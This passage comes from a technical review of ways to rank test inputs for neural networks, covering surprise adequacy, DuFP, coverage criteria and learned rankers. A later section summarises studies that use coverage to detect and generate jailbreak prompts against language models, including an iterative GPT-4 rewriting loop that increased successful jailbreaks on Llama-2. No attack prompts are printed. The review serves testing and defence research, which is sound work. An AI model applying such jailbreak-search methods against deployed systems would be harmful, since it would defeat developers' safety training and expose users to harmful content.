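The results depend heavily on which layer the trace comes from. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell adversarial images, which an attack algorithm alters slightly to make the network fail, from ordinary ones by their surprise alone. They scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a CIFAR-10 network, LSA scored 0.93 for one attack with traces from an early layer and 0.59 with traces from the deepest. For another attack, it scored 0.63 at the first layer and over 0.99 at the deepest. A tester who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect therefore has no obvious way to choose a layer.

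Chance in training also affects the results. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit classifier 100 times, varying only the random elements of training. LSA's AUROC for adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across these networks, while DSA's varied much less.

DSA's main drawback is the time and memory it needs. It searches the training traces for each test input, so the work grows with the size of the test set multiplied by the size of the training set. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, that means computing about 600 million distances, each over every neuron in the trace. Weiss and Tonella measured an average of 1,060 seconds to rank an MNIST test set by DSA, compared with about one second for DeepGini. They also calculated that handling 256 inputs at once could take more than 98 gigabytes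 of memory.

Better code and smaller samples of the training data make surprise much faster to compute. On a laptop, Weiss and colleagues cut the time for DSA on MNIST from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds without changing the method. Using only a third of the training data lowered DSA's ability to detect adversarial images by less than 1%, and picking that third at random worked about as well as two more elaborate sampling schemes. Kim, Feldt and Yoo later reported in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023) that sampling makes surprise practical even for ImageNet.

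### How well surprise ranks failures

These are Weiss and Tonella's APFD scores, in percent, for ranking inputs by raw surprise, most surprising first. The first figure is for the ordinary test set and the second for the one with corrupted inputs. LSA and the Mahalanobis version compare each input with its predicted class.

| Ranker | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
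| DSA | 92.48 / 69.73 | 76.71 / 71.48 | 61.17 / 57.93 | 66.20 / 65.18 | 1,060 s |
| LSA | 87.47 / 65.13 | 60.99 / 64.26 | 49.77 / 47.28 | 55.83 / 56.14 | 152 s |
| Mahalanobis | 89.86 / 68.64 | 64.34 / 64.29 | 56.13 / 52.98 | 65.78 / 64.14 | 60 s |
| DeepGini | 98.22 / 87.80 | 86.35 / 72.36 | 70.89 / 68.90 | 73.52 / 68.93 | 1 s |

DSA is the best of the surprise scores, and LSA does no better than random order on CIFAR-10. Adding corrupted inputs to the pool narrowed the gap between DSA and DeepGini on some datasets but not all, even though these inputs look less like the training data. DSA nearly matched DeepGini on Fashion-MNIST, and the gap halved on film reviews, but it grew from 6 points to 18 on MNIST.

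Surprise is much better at detecting altered inputs. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, DSA distinguished corrupted digits from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.84, and adversarial digits with 0.97. But detecting a corrupted digit counts as a success in that test even if the network still reads the digit correctly, in which case a tester looking for failures has wasted a label.

### Unusual inputs and ambiguous inputs

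Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons to doubt a prediction. An input is atypical if it lies far from the training examples of its predicted class. It is ambiguous if another class fits it almost as well.

Suppose someone writes a 0 with such a thick pen that the ring fills the whole image. Few training zeros look like this, but no other digit does either, and the network correctly calls it a 0. A ranking by surprise would put this input near the top because it is atypical, even though it is not ambiguous and reveals no error. Now suppose the network mistakes a hastily written 4 with an almost closed top for a 9. The training data contain many such digits, so the input's trace has plenty of close neighbours. A surprise score can easily miss this error, while an uncertainty score should find it.

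Some failures are neither atypical nor ambiguous. If the writer closes the top of the 4 completely, its trace may fall in the middle of the training 9s' traces. The network will then be confident, the input will look like an ordinary 9, and it will rank near the bottom on both kinds of score.

Li and colleagues classify the margin as a measure of ambiguity and the highest softmax probability as a measure of atypicality, but their results give little support for this distinction. The APFD scores of the two rankers differ by less than 0.3 points in all 18 settings they tested, so the highest probability seems to carry almost the same information as the margin.

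### Neighbours and saved copies of the network

DATIS, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, combines uncertainty and distance. It first gives each test input an uncertainty score based on its distances to the nearest training examples. It then uses the distances among the chosen inputs to remove those that probably reveal the same fault. DATIS uses labelled training data, whereas the neighbour method in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* uses other, unlabelled test inputs. DATIS beat 15 other methods on eight combinations of data and network.

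The second step of DATIS discards inputs, so the method does not produce a full ordering. Li and colleagues therefore ranked inputs by the first step alone in their 2026 comparison. On ordinary texts from DBPedia, a large collection of encyclopedia entries, this ranking had the best APFD of any method, with 95.7 against 90.7 for DeepGini. It scored below DeepGini on ordinary data from all five other datasets, and on adversarial house numbers it scored 47.7, slightly worse than random order.

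Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, make use of the network's history. When training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data, the traces of each class often bunch tightly around their mean, and the classes spread out at nearly equal angles. Researchers call this neural collapse. The method assumes that predictions for easy inputs will stay much the same while this pattern forms, and that predictions for difficult ones will move around. It works as follows:

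1. Save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data, and discard the earliest 10%.
2. For each checkpoint, measure how evenly the last layer's weights spread the classes apart. Choose 30 checkpoints that cover the full range of this measure, always including the final network.
3. For each test input, compute how far the checkpoints' probabilities differ, on average, from those of the final network.
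4. Add this instability to one minus the final network's margin, after putting both on a common scale.

The instability in step 3 is the average total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD}(x) = \frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{m \in S}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl|p_j^{(m)}(x) - p_j^{(T)}(x)\bigr|$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen checkpoints and $T$ is the final network. If the final network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, but an earlier checkpoint gave them 40% and 60%, that checkpoint contributes a difference of 0.5.

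This method is closer to an uncertainty measure than a surprise measure, because it doesn't measure distance from the training data. It can still rank an input higher when the network misclassifies it with high confidence, if earlier checkpoints disagreed with the final prediction. Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 pairs of dataset and network, scoring each ranking by its area relative to that of a perfect ordering. It came first on 13 pairs and averaged 0.909, compared with 0.883 for DeepGini. Raw DSA came close to DeepGini. The largest gain was for a transformer network that classified film reviews, where the new method scored 0.844 and DeepGini 0.725. On most of the image networks, the gain was 0.02 or less.

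With the other parts of the method removed, instability averaged 0.885, hardly better than DeepGini. Choosing the checkpoints by their geometry raised the average to 0.903, and adding the margin produced the rest of the improvement. The method requires saved checkpoints, which rules out most purchased models. It also runs up to 30 networks on the pool. For the largest image network, this took over six minutes, plus about two and a half minutes to choose the checkpoints, compared with 19 seconds for the uncertainty scores.

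### DuFP

DuFP, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each test input one score for ambiguity and another for atypicality, then adds the two. It computes both scores from estimates of how densely each class's training traces surround the input.

The trace comes from the layer just before the output, and DuFP rescales it to a length of one, so only the pattern of activations matters and not their overall strength. For each class $c$, DuFP draws a ball around the test trace $z$ and lets it grow until it holds a fixed share $\eta$ of that class's training traces. If the radius at that point is $r_c(z)$, the estimated density is

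$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c(z)^d}$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions. A small ball means a dense neighbourhood. The share is tiny: with the recommended setting and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the ball stops growing at about seven images per class. Using a share rather than a fixed count keeps large and small classes comparable.

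Bayes' rule turns the densities into a probability for each class by multiplying each density by the share $\pi_c$ of the training data that belongs to the class. Let $\hat c$ be the class that the network predicts and $c^*$ the strongest competitor. The two scores are

$$s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{\hat f(z \mid c^*)\,\pi_{c^*}}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)\,\pi_{\hat c}}, \qquad s_{\text{atyp}} = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)}$$

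DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 across the test pool, and computes $0.8 \times \text{ambiguity} + 0.2 \times \text{atypicality}$.

If all classes are the same size, the constants and the dimension $d$ disappear in the rescaling. Ambiguity then depends only on the ratio of two radii, $r_{\hat c}/r_{c^*}$, and atypicality only on $r_{\hat c}$. Take a pool in which both the ratio and the radius for the predicted class range from 0.1 to 1:

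| Input | Radius, predicted class | Radius, competitor | Ambiguity | Atypicality | DuFP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty 4 that resembles a 9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Unfamiliar shape | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ambiguity alone would rank the hasty 4 first. Adding atypicality moves the unfamiliar shape ahead of it and leaves the ordinary 0 last. The unfamiliar shape also has a high ambiguity score. Traces have length one, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and an input far from its own class cannot be many times farther from the next one. The ambiguity score therefore partly reflects atypicality.

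Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods. Two of these select inputs without ranking them, so the ranking comparison used the other 21 and the shortened form of DATIS. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. Its average rank was 1.2, and the runners-up averaged 5.8. Each cell of the table gives DuFP's APFD, followed by DeepGini's.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Corrupted | Adversarial |
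|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.5 / 83.7 | 55.9 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8 / 77.2 | 72.5 / 70.1 | 55.6 / 49.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9 / 88.7 | 90.0 / 87.8 | 65.8 / 50.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.4 / 86.9 | 86.6 / 86.0 | 85.1 / 84.3 |
| AG News | 86.3 / 85.1 | 74.8 / 73.2 | 76.5 / 75.8 |
| DBPedia | 95.6 / 90.7 | 81.8 / 80.7 | 84.7 / 82.7 |

The biggest gains are on adversarial images of clothing and house numbers, where DeepGini is close to random. The scores look low partly because so many inputs fail. Half the images in each adversarial pool are attacked, and if every attack on the clothing classifier succeeded, even a perfect ordering would score only about 73.

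The study's margins over the surprise methods are less informative. Li and colleagues report that DuFP's APFD was at least 48% higher, on average, than that of each surprise method, but they ranked inputs by surprise coverage, another measure from the 2018 paper, rather than by raw surprise. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and counts the share that contain at least one input. In a ranking by coverage, an input only moves forward if it fills an empty bucket. Weiss and Tonella used 1,000 buckets, so at most 1,000 inputs can move forward and the rest tie. In the DuFP study, DSA scored between 49 and 51 in every setting where it ran, as expected from a mostly arbitrary order, so a fair comparison with raw DSA is still missing.

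Ambiguity contributes more to DuFP than atypicality does. Rankings that used both usually gave the best results, but the best weight on atypicality was small. Li and colleagues chose 0.2 using labelled data held out from the training set. For ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and few examples of each, the same procedure gave 0.01. Atypicality therefore had almost no effect on that ranking, and DuFP beat DeepGini by less than one point.

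DuFP took 11 to 35 seconds on the three datasets of small images and about 19 minutes on DBPedia, which has 560,000 training texts. The softmax scores took less than a tenth of a second on all of them. Much of DuFP's time goes into collecting the training traces, which a tester can store and reuse. The method needs access to the training data and the network's activations, and its density estimates are less reliable for classes with very few examples. The rescaling also depends on the whole pool, so adding one extreme input can change the order of the others. DuFP works only for networks that choose from a fixed list of classes, so it can't be used for those that output steering angles or generate text.

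### Reaching failures that uncertainty misses

Surprise could find failures that uncertainty misses, because a network can become more confident as an input's trace moves away from the training data. A classifier's raw class scores are weighted sums of the activations in its last hidden layer, plus constants. If an unfamiliar input doubles all those activations, then, leaving the constants aside, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the highest probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. An uncertainty score would rank this input lower, while LSA or the Mahalanobis distance would normally rank it higher. The change would not affect DuFP, which rescales every trace to the same length.

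DuFP's results on adversarial images are the best evidence so far that distances in feature space can help where softmax scores fail. But these images are artificial, and none of the ranking experiments above recorded how much harm a failure would do or how often it would occur in use.

Surprise also depends on how the network represents the input. If the wet seam in the runway example produces the same activations as a painted centre line, its surprise is low. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem on MNIST. In the deepest hidden layer, images from one attack had lower LSA than ordinary test images, and the AUROC fell to 0.38. LSA's AUROC was above 0.99 in earlier layers, and so was DSA's in the deepest layer. The deepest layer therefore still held the information that distinguished the altered images, but LSA could not recover it. TaxiNet predicts quantities rather than classes, so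 DSA and DuFP cannot be used on it. A tester could use LSA or the Mahalanobis distance, but would have to pick a layer without knowing which layers have different activations for the seam and the line.

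## Coverage: ranking by which parts of the network are exercised

A coverage score counts how many parts of the network an input activates, or how many it activates that earlier test inputs did not. The idea comes from code coverage in ordinary software testing. Surprise also uses the activations inside the network, but it measures how far they are from those of the training data.

### The analogy with code coverage

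Code coverage is useful because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that it never runs. Suppose a payroll program has a special rule for employees who leave in February, and none of the tests includes such an employee. A coverage report shows the programmer that the lines for this rule never ran, and the programmer can then write a test for them.

DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017, applied the idea to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on the approach in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They describe the approach as assuming that tests which explore more of a model's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors.

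The analogy is imperfect because a neuron, unlike a line of code, may not have a definite function. A programmer can read the February rule and work out what it should do, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features of an image, and its effect on the output depends on many other neurons. Most networks also have no natural equivalent of a line that never ran, because every input passes through every layer. The tester therefore has to decide how active a neuron must be to count as exercised.

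That decision can change the result greatly. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured the coverage of sets of 5,000 texts on several language models. On Llama-2, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the texts covered 97% of neurons at an activation threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. On BERT, a much smaller model from Google, they covered every neuron at the lowest threshold, so no further text could have increased coverage there.

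### Four definitions

Weiss and Tonella describe the main methods for measuring coverage. Each method turns an input into a list of true-or-false entries, called the input's coverage profile. The coverage of a test set is the share of entries that are true for at least one of its inputs.

- **Neuron activation coverage** has one entry per neuron, which is true if the activation exceeds a threshold.
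- **k-multisection coverage** takes the range of activations that each neuron showed on the training data and divides it into $k$ equal sections. Each section is a separate entry.
- **Boundary coverage** has two entries per neuron, one for activations below the training range and one for activations above it. A tester can widen the range by some number of standard deviations to count only extreme activations. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper entry.
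- **Top-k coverage** has one entry per neuron, which is true if the neuron is among the $k$ most active in its layer.

For a test set $T$ and a network with $N$ neurons, where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, the first two are

$$\text{NAC}(T) = \frac{\bigl|\{\,i : a_i(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\bigr|}{N}$$

$$\text{KMNC}(T) = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\{\,s : a_i(x) \in S_{i,s} \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\bigr|$$

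where $t$ is the threshold and $S_{i,s}$ is section $s$ of neuron $i$'s training range.

For example, a neuron's activations might range from 0 to 10 on the training data, while three test inputs give it activations of 1, 3 and 12. With a threshold of 5, only the input at 12 covers the neuron. If the range is divided into five sections of width 2, the inputs at 1 and 3 each cover one section, and the input at 12 covers none because it lies outside the range. Boundary coverage has two entries for the neuron, one for activations below the range and one for activations above it. The input at 12 covers the upper entry, and the other inputs cover neither. Top-k coverage depends on the rest of the layer, so an activation of 3 covers the neuron if the layer's other neurons have lower activations.

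Of these measures, boundary coverage is the most similar to surprise, because it counts only activations that the training data never produced. Coverage also works for networks that predict a steering angle, since none of the definitions depends on classes.

### Total coverage and added coverage

A tester can turn coverage into a ranking in two ways. Ranking by total coverage puts the inputs with the most true entries first. Ranking by added coverage starts with the same input, then repeatedly picks the input that covers the most entries not yet covered.

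Suppose a network has five neurons and the pool holds three inputs:

| Input | Neurons activated | Place by total coverage | Place by added coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 |

B activates three neurons and C only one, so B comes second by total coverage. But A already activates all three of B's neurons, while C adds neuron 5, so C comes second by added coverage.

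Total coverage is quick to compute, but it can fill the top of the list with near-copies of the same input. Added coverage avoids this, which helps a tester who wants to find different faults. It takes much longer, though, because all the remaining inputs must be checked again after each choice. Ordering 10,000 inputs this way takes up to about 50 million comparisons.

Ranking by added coverage also stops working once A and C have covered all five neurons, because no other input can add anything and the rest of the list is in arbitrary order. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 1,000 failures, and the first 100 inputs cover everything. Even if all 100 fail, the other 900 failures are scattered at random, and the APFD is about 0.55, compared with 0.95 for a perfect ordering. A finer criterion such as k-multisection coverage can distinguish inputs for longer, but its later choices may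 depend on trivial differences between them.

### Whether higher coverage reveals more failures

The argument for ranking by coverage has four steps:

1. A network fails only in certain internal states, as a program with a bug fails only when certain lines run.
2. A coverage criterion divides the internal states finely enough to separate those that produce failures from those that do not.
3. An input that covers something new is therefore more likely to fail than one that covers nothing new.
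4. Tests with higher coverage therefore reveal more failures.

A network's activations determine its output, so it fails only in certain internal states. Most coverage criteria don't reliably separate these states from harmless ones, because they measure neurons one at a time, while a failure can depend on a combination. Suppose a network fails only when neurons 1 and 2 are both active. If one harmless input activates neuron 1 and another activates neuron 2, both neurons are already covered, so an input that activates both and causes the failure adds no coverage. Counting combinations instead isn't practical, because even 50 neurons that are either on or off have more than a thousand trillion combinations.

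*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports a preliminary study in which adversarial examples turned up throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. Reaching a new region is therefore weak evidence that the network fails there. Many coverage tools generate tests by altering inputs until the network makes a mistake. The paper suggests that this search explains their earlier successes, since it is likely to find mistakes whether or not it also raises coverage.

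Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust, meaning better at resisting small changes to their inputs. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each one with three algorithms, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. They then measured each network's robustness and its coverage under eight criteria. The rank correlations between neuron coverage and a robustness score, which are based on comparing networks in pairs, were between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was the more robust one in only about 36% to 42% of pairs.

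This is indirect evidence about ranking individual inputs, because robustness is a property of the whole network. It mainly casts doubt on whether testing and retraining for coverage will make a network safer.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a more direct test by deliberately raising coverage. They added a reward for activating more neurons to two attack algorithms. In most configurations, higher coverage came with fewer defects found, less natural inputs and a narrower spread of predicted classes. If coverage caused tests to reveal failures, raising it should have revealed more defects. The experiment used generated inputs, though, and results could differ for a pool of real photographs.

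Studies of ranking do use fixed pools, and coverage does badly in them too. Feng and colleagues found that DeepGini beat coverage at ranking failures, and Weiss and Tonella found the same in their replication. DeepGini was also faster and better at choosing retraining data.

### The case for coverage

Guo and colleagues describe three uses for coverage: judging whether a test set is thorough, steering the generation of new tests, and choosing which inputs to label. Coverage could still be useful for the first two even if it ranks failures poorly. But they leave the critics' objection unresolved, listing the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the open challenges in their survey.

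There is good evidence that coverage reflects the variety of a test set. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 varied texts with sets made of many slightly altered copies of a small subset of those texts. A useful measure of variety should score the original texts highest, even against a larger set of near-copies. The coverage criteria put the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 settings for classification tasks. They also scored texts from two classes higher than the same number of texts from one class in 30 of 33 settings.

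Variety helps a tester estimate accuracy or avoid labelling the same thing twice, but it doesn't necessarily find more failures. If 3% of the pool fails and coverage is unrelated to failure, the first 100 inputs will contain about three failures, however varied they are.

Other defenders accept that the early criteria were too crude and propose better ones. The best known is Neural Coverage, or NLC, from 2023. It considers all the neurons in a layer together and measures how much their activations vary and which ones vary together:

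$$\text{NLC}(T) = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{i,j} \bigl|\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)\bigr|$$

The covariance $\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)$ over the test set is large when the activations of neurons $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together. When $i = j$, it is the variance of a single neuron's activation.

NLC addresses the problem of combinations, at least for pairs of neurons, but creates a new one. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that it breaks two basic rules: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. With a single neuron, for example, two tests with activations of 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, and adding a third test with an activation of 5 breaks the first rule by lowering the variance to 16.7.

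A modified version, NLC+, skips any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the three tests arrive as 0, 10, 5, the last one is skipped and the score stays at 25. If they arrive as 0, 5, 10, all three count and the score is 16.7. This is a problem because ranking requires a stable measure of how much each input adds.

### Errors and harmless noise in language models

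Current language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Ren and colleagues tested transformers with between 12 million and seven billion parameters on tasks such as sorting news articles, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, translating and summarising.

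Their main experiment tests whether inputs the model misclassifies are more likely to increase coverage. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. For the noise set, they changed characters or words without changing the model's prediction. For the error set, attack algorithms made similar changes until the prediction was wrong. They then measured how much coverage rose when they added each set to the original texts. If coverage responds to errors, the error set should raise it much more than the noise set does.

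The table shows the increase in percentage points, first for noise and then for errors. Decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, are the type used in today's chatbots.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
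| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |

Boundary coverage rose by about 20 points in every case, but almost all of the increase came from the texts being new rather than from the errors. Ren and colleagues report that errors raised coverage by an average of about 0.3 percentage points more than noise did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage carries some information about errors. But it carries far too little to rank by, because a text with a harmless typing mistake would rank nearly as high as one that fools the model.

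Coverage did better as a guide for generating tests. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 altered versions by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes produced 1,589 versions that the models misclassified. Keeping any version that raised neuron activation coverage and altering it further produced 1,604. Using boundary coverage instead produced 1,815, and combining three criteria produced 2,045, 29% more than random changes.

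Part of that gain may not come from coverage. The guided search alters texts it has already altered, while the random baseline starts from the original texts, so the guided search can make more changes to one text. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of altered texts but choose them at random. The failures were also ordinary, such as a news article put under the wrong heading. The study didn't test for harmful output, and it leaves attacks that hide instructions in a prompt to future work.

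### Ordinary prompts and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether such prompts activate different neurons from ordinary prompts. They tested four models and five coverage criteria. They left out k-multisection and boundary coverage because finding each neuron's normal range would have meant running the models on all their training data. Storing the activations for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

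They began with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added 500 of another kind: paraphrases of the ordinary prompts, harmful requests in plain words, or known jailbreaks from a public collection. These are the relative increases in neuron activation coverage, in percent, for the attention layers:

| Model | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.94 | 3.60 | 7.94 |
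| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.20 | 10.37 | 18.87 |
| Pythia-12B | 4.78 | 7.54 | 24.07 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 2.70 | 3.40 | 10.05 |

Jailbreaks added the most coverage in every model. Top-k coverage gave similar results. A criterion that counts distinct patterns of top neurons was too sensitive to be useful, because on Llama-2 nearly every prompt formed its own pattern in the attention layers, so by this measure paraphrases were as new as jailbreaks.

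Two details count against the conclusion that coverage detects dangerous behaviour. First, the largest increase was on Pythia, which has no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may stand out in such models because they use unusual templates and instructions. Second, the contrast between jailbreaks and paraphrases was strongest at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and in the larger models it faded as the answer went on. Coverage at the end of the prompt describes only the prompt, so it is the same whether the model then refuses or complies, and however often it complies over repeated attempts.

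Two of Zhou and colleagues' applications use coverage to recognise known types of attack. One is a small classifier that uses the number of active neurons in each block of the model to decide whether a prompt is ordinary or a jailbreak. It was right 93.6% of the time on average, including on attack methods that were not in its training data. For Pythia, however, it also flagged about 18% of the questions in a harmless dataset as attacks.

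The other application, which the paper calls test case prioritization, uses a cut-off rather than a full ranking. A prompt gets priority if it adds more coverage than the average paraphrase. On a pool of 500 paraphrases and 500 known jailbreaks, this sorted 84% to 91% of prompts correctly, depending on the model. A tester who has a list of known jailbreaks doesn't need coverage to pick them out, and the test doesn't show whether the high-priority prompts are the ones that succeed.

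The third application does look for new successful jailbreak prompts. Zhou and colleagues took five jailbreak prompts and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in ten ways. They kept the version that added the most coverage on Llama-2, had GPT-4 rewrite that one, and continued for five rounds. The number of successful prompts grew from 6 in the first round to 32 in the fifth, compared with 2 and 12 when they chose the version at random.

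This is the study's best evidence that coverage can help find failures, because success depended on what the model did. But all 250 prompts come from five starting points, and one lucky rewrite can lead to many similar successes. The study counts successful prompts, not distinct weaknesses or kinds of harm, so the 32 could be variations on a few attacks that already worked.

### Coverage of safety-related representations

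Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons in a language model have nothing to do with safety, so counting all of them adds noise. Their method, published in February 2026, counts only activity related to harmful topics:

1. Collect about 100 harmful prompts that represent the kinds of harm to test for. This is the calibration set.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations in its middle layers.
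3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce the thousands of activations to 64 directions.
4. For each test prompt, measure how far its activations extend along each direction.
5. Compute coverage from these 64 numbers instead of from the individual neurons.

The measurement in step 4 is

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\bigl(h(x) - \mu_0\bigr)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$, $\mu_0$ is the average over the calibration set and $v_j$ is direction $j$. Some of the directions match recognisable topics, such as weapons, harassment or self-harm.

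RACC combines six criteria. Three measure each direction separately and closely resemble neuron activation, top-k and k-multisection coverage. The other three measure combinations of directions by counting the pairs that a single prompt activates together, the clusters of similar prompts that the test set reaches, and the clusters for which the set includes an outlying prompt.

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three chat models with about seven billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. They took the harmful prompts from two public benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. They started with a set of harmful requests, added different kinds of prompts, and compared the average change in RACC's criteria with that in five neuron criteria. The figures are percentages, with RACC's first.

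| Added prompts | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8 / 8.8 | 11.0 / 7.9 |
| Paraphrases | 1.7 / 7.8 | 6.7 / 21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8 / 21.6 | 2.7 / 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 / 9.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 |

Wei and colleagues found that harmless prompts raised neuron coverage far more than successful jailbreaks did, whereas the results of Zhou and colleagues might suggest the opposite. The difference is probably because Wei and colleagues started with harmful requests and Zhou and colleagues with ordinary prompts. In both studies, coverage rose most for the kind of prompt the starting set lacked, and the increase had little to do with how dangerous the prompts were.

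Harmless prompts add little to RACC's coverage, which is an improvement. RACC is less able to separate successful jailbreaks from other harmful requests. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised coverage by 7.7% and other harmful requests raised it by 5.8%. On ORBench with a larger model, Vicuna-13B, the increases were almost identical, at 5.1% and 5.0%. RACC therefore seems to depend mainly on how many harmful topics a prompt set covers, and less on whether the model complies.

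In Wei and colleagues' case study, the top prompt on the criterion that counts pairs of directions was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 of the 64 directions at once, which makes 276 pairs, or about 14% of those possible. The topic is close to crime and privacy, but a truthful answer would harm nobody.

Wei and colleagues also ranked prompts with RACC in two experiments. In the first, half of each pool consisted of useful harmful prompts, and the rest were paraphrases and harmless instructions. On SorryBench, the first half of RACC's ranking contained about 70% of the useful prompts, compared with 25% for neuron coverage. A random order would have put about half of them there, so neuron coverage did worse than random. Like the sorting test by Zhou and colleagues, this experiment shows that a method can separate types of prompt, but it doesn't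 show that the method finds failures.

The second experiment is closer to real prioritization. The pool contained attempted jailbreaks, 70% of which had failed, and the aim was to rank the successful ones first. The area under the curve of successes found was 0.66 for RACC and 0.56 for neuron coverage, compared with about 0.5 for random order. Halfway through, RACC had found 110 successes on average and neuron coverage had found 89. RACC's successes covered 37 of SorryBench's 44 categories of harm, while those found by neuron coverage covered 33.

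RACC can thus move successful attacks somewhat earlier in the order and spread them over more kinds of harm, but its advantage over random order is modest. Wei and colleagues compared RACC only with neuron coverage, a weak baseline. Comparing it with an uncertainty score and with a simple classifier trained on the same 100 calibration prompts would show whether coverage adds anything.

The calibration set also limits what RACC can find. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues built it from only two categories of harm. Prompts from other categories produced 25% less coverage than the same number of prompts from those two. This supports their claim that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that prompts about a kind of harm that nobody thought to include will tend to add less coverage and rank lower. Because the experiment measured only coverage, it doesn't show how much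 this matters for finding successful attacks. Researchers could test that by leaving one category out of the calibration set and checking how early the ranking reaches successful attacks from that category.

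## Learning to predict failures from earlier ones

RACC needs example prompts, but it doesn't use a record of which ones the model failed on. A team that has tested a network before usually has labelled inputs and knows which ones the network got wrong. A learned ranker is a second model trained on that record. It takes measurements of an input, such as an uncertainty score, and estimates the chance that the network under test will fail on that input. The tester then checks the inputs with the highest estimates first.

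Uncertainty, surprise and coverage scores each use a fixed assumption about which inputs are risky. A learned ranker can instead combine several warning signs and learn from past results how much each one matters for a particular network.

### Small changes to the model and the input

PRIMA, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers plant small bugs in a program to see whether their tests detect them. PRIMA makes many slightly altered copies of the network and of each input, and counts how often the prediction changes, since a prediction that changes more easily is more likely to be wrong.

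Suppose the prediction for one handwritten digit changes in 40 of 100 altered networks and for 5 of 100 altered images, while the prediction for another changes in 5 networks and for 40 images. Adding the counts would tie the two digits. PRIMA's ranking model learns from labelled inputs which kind of change better predicts a failure, so it can rank one digit above the other.

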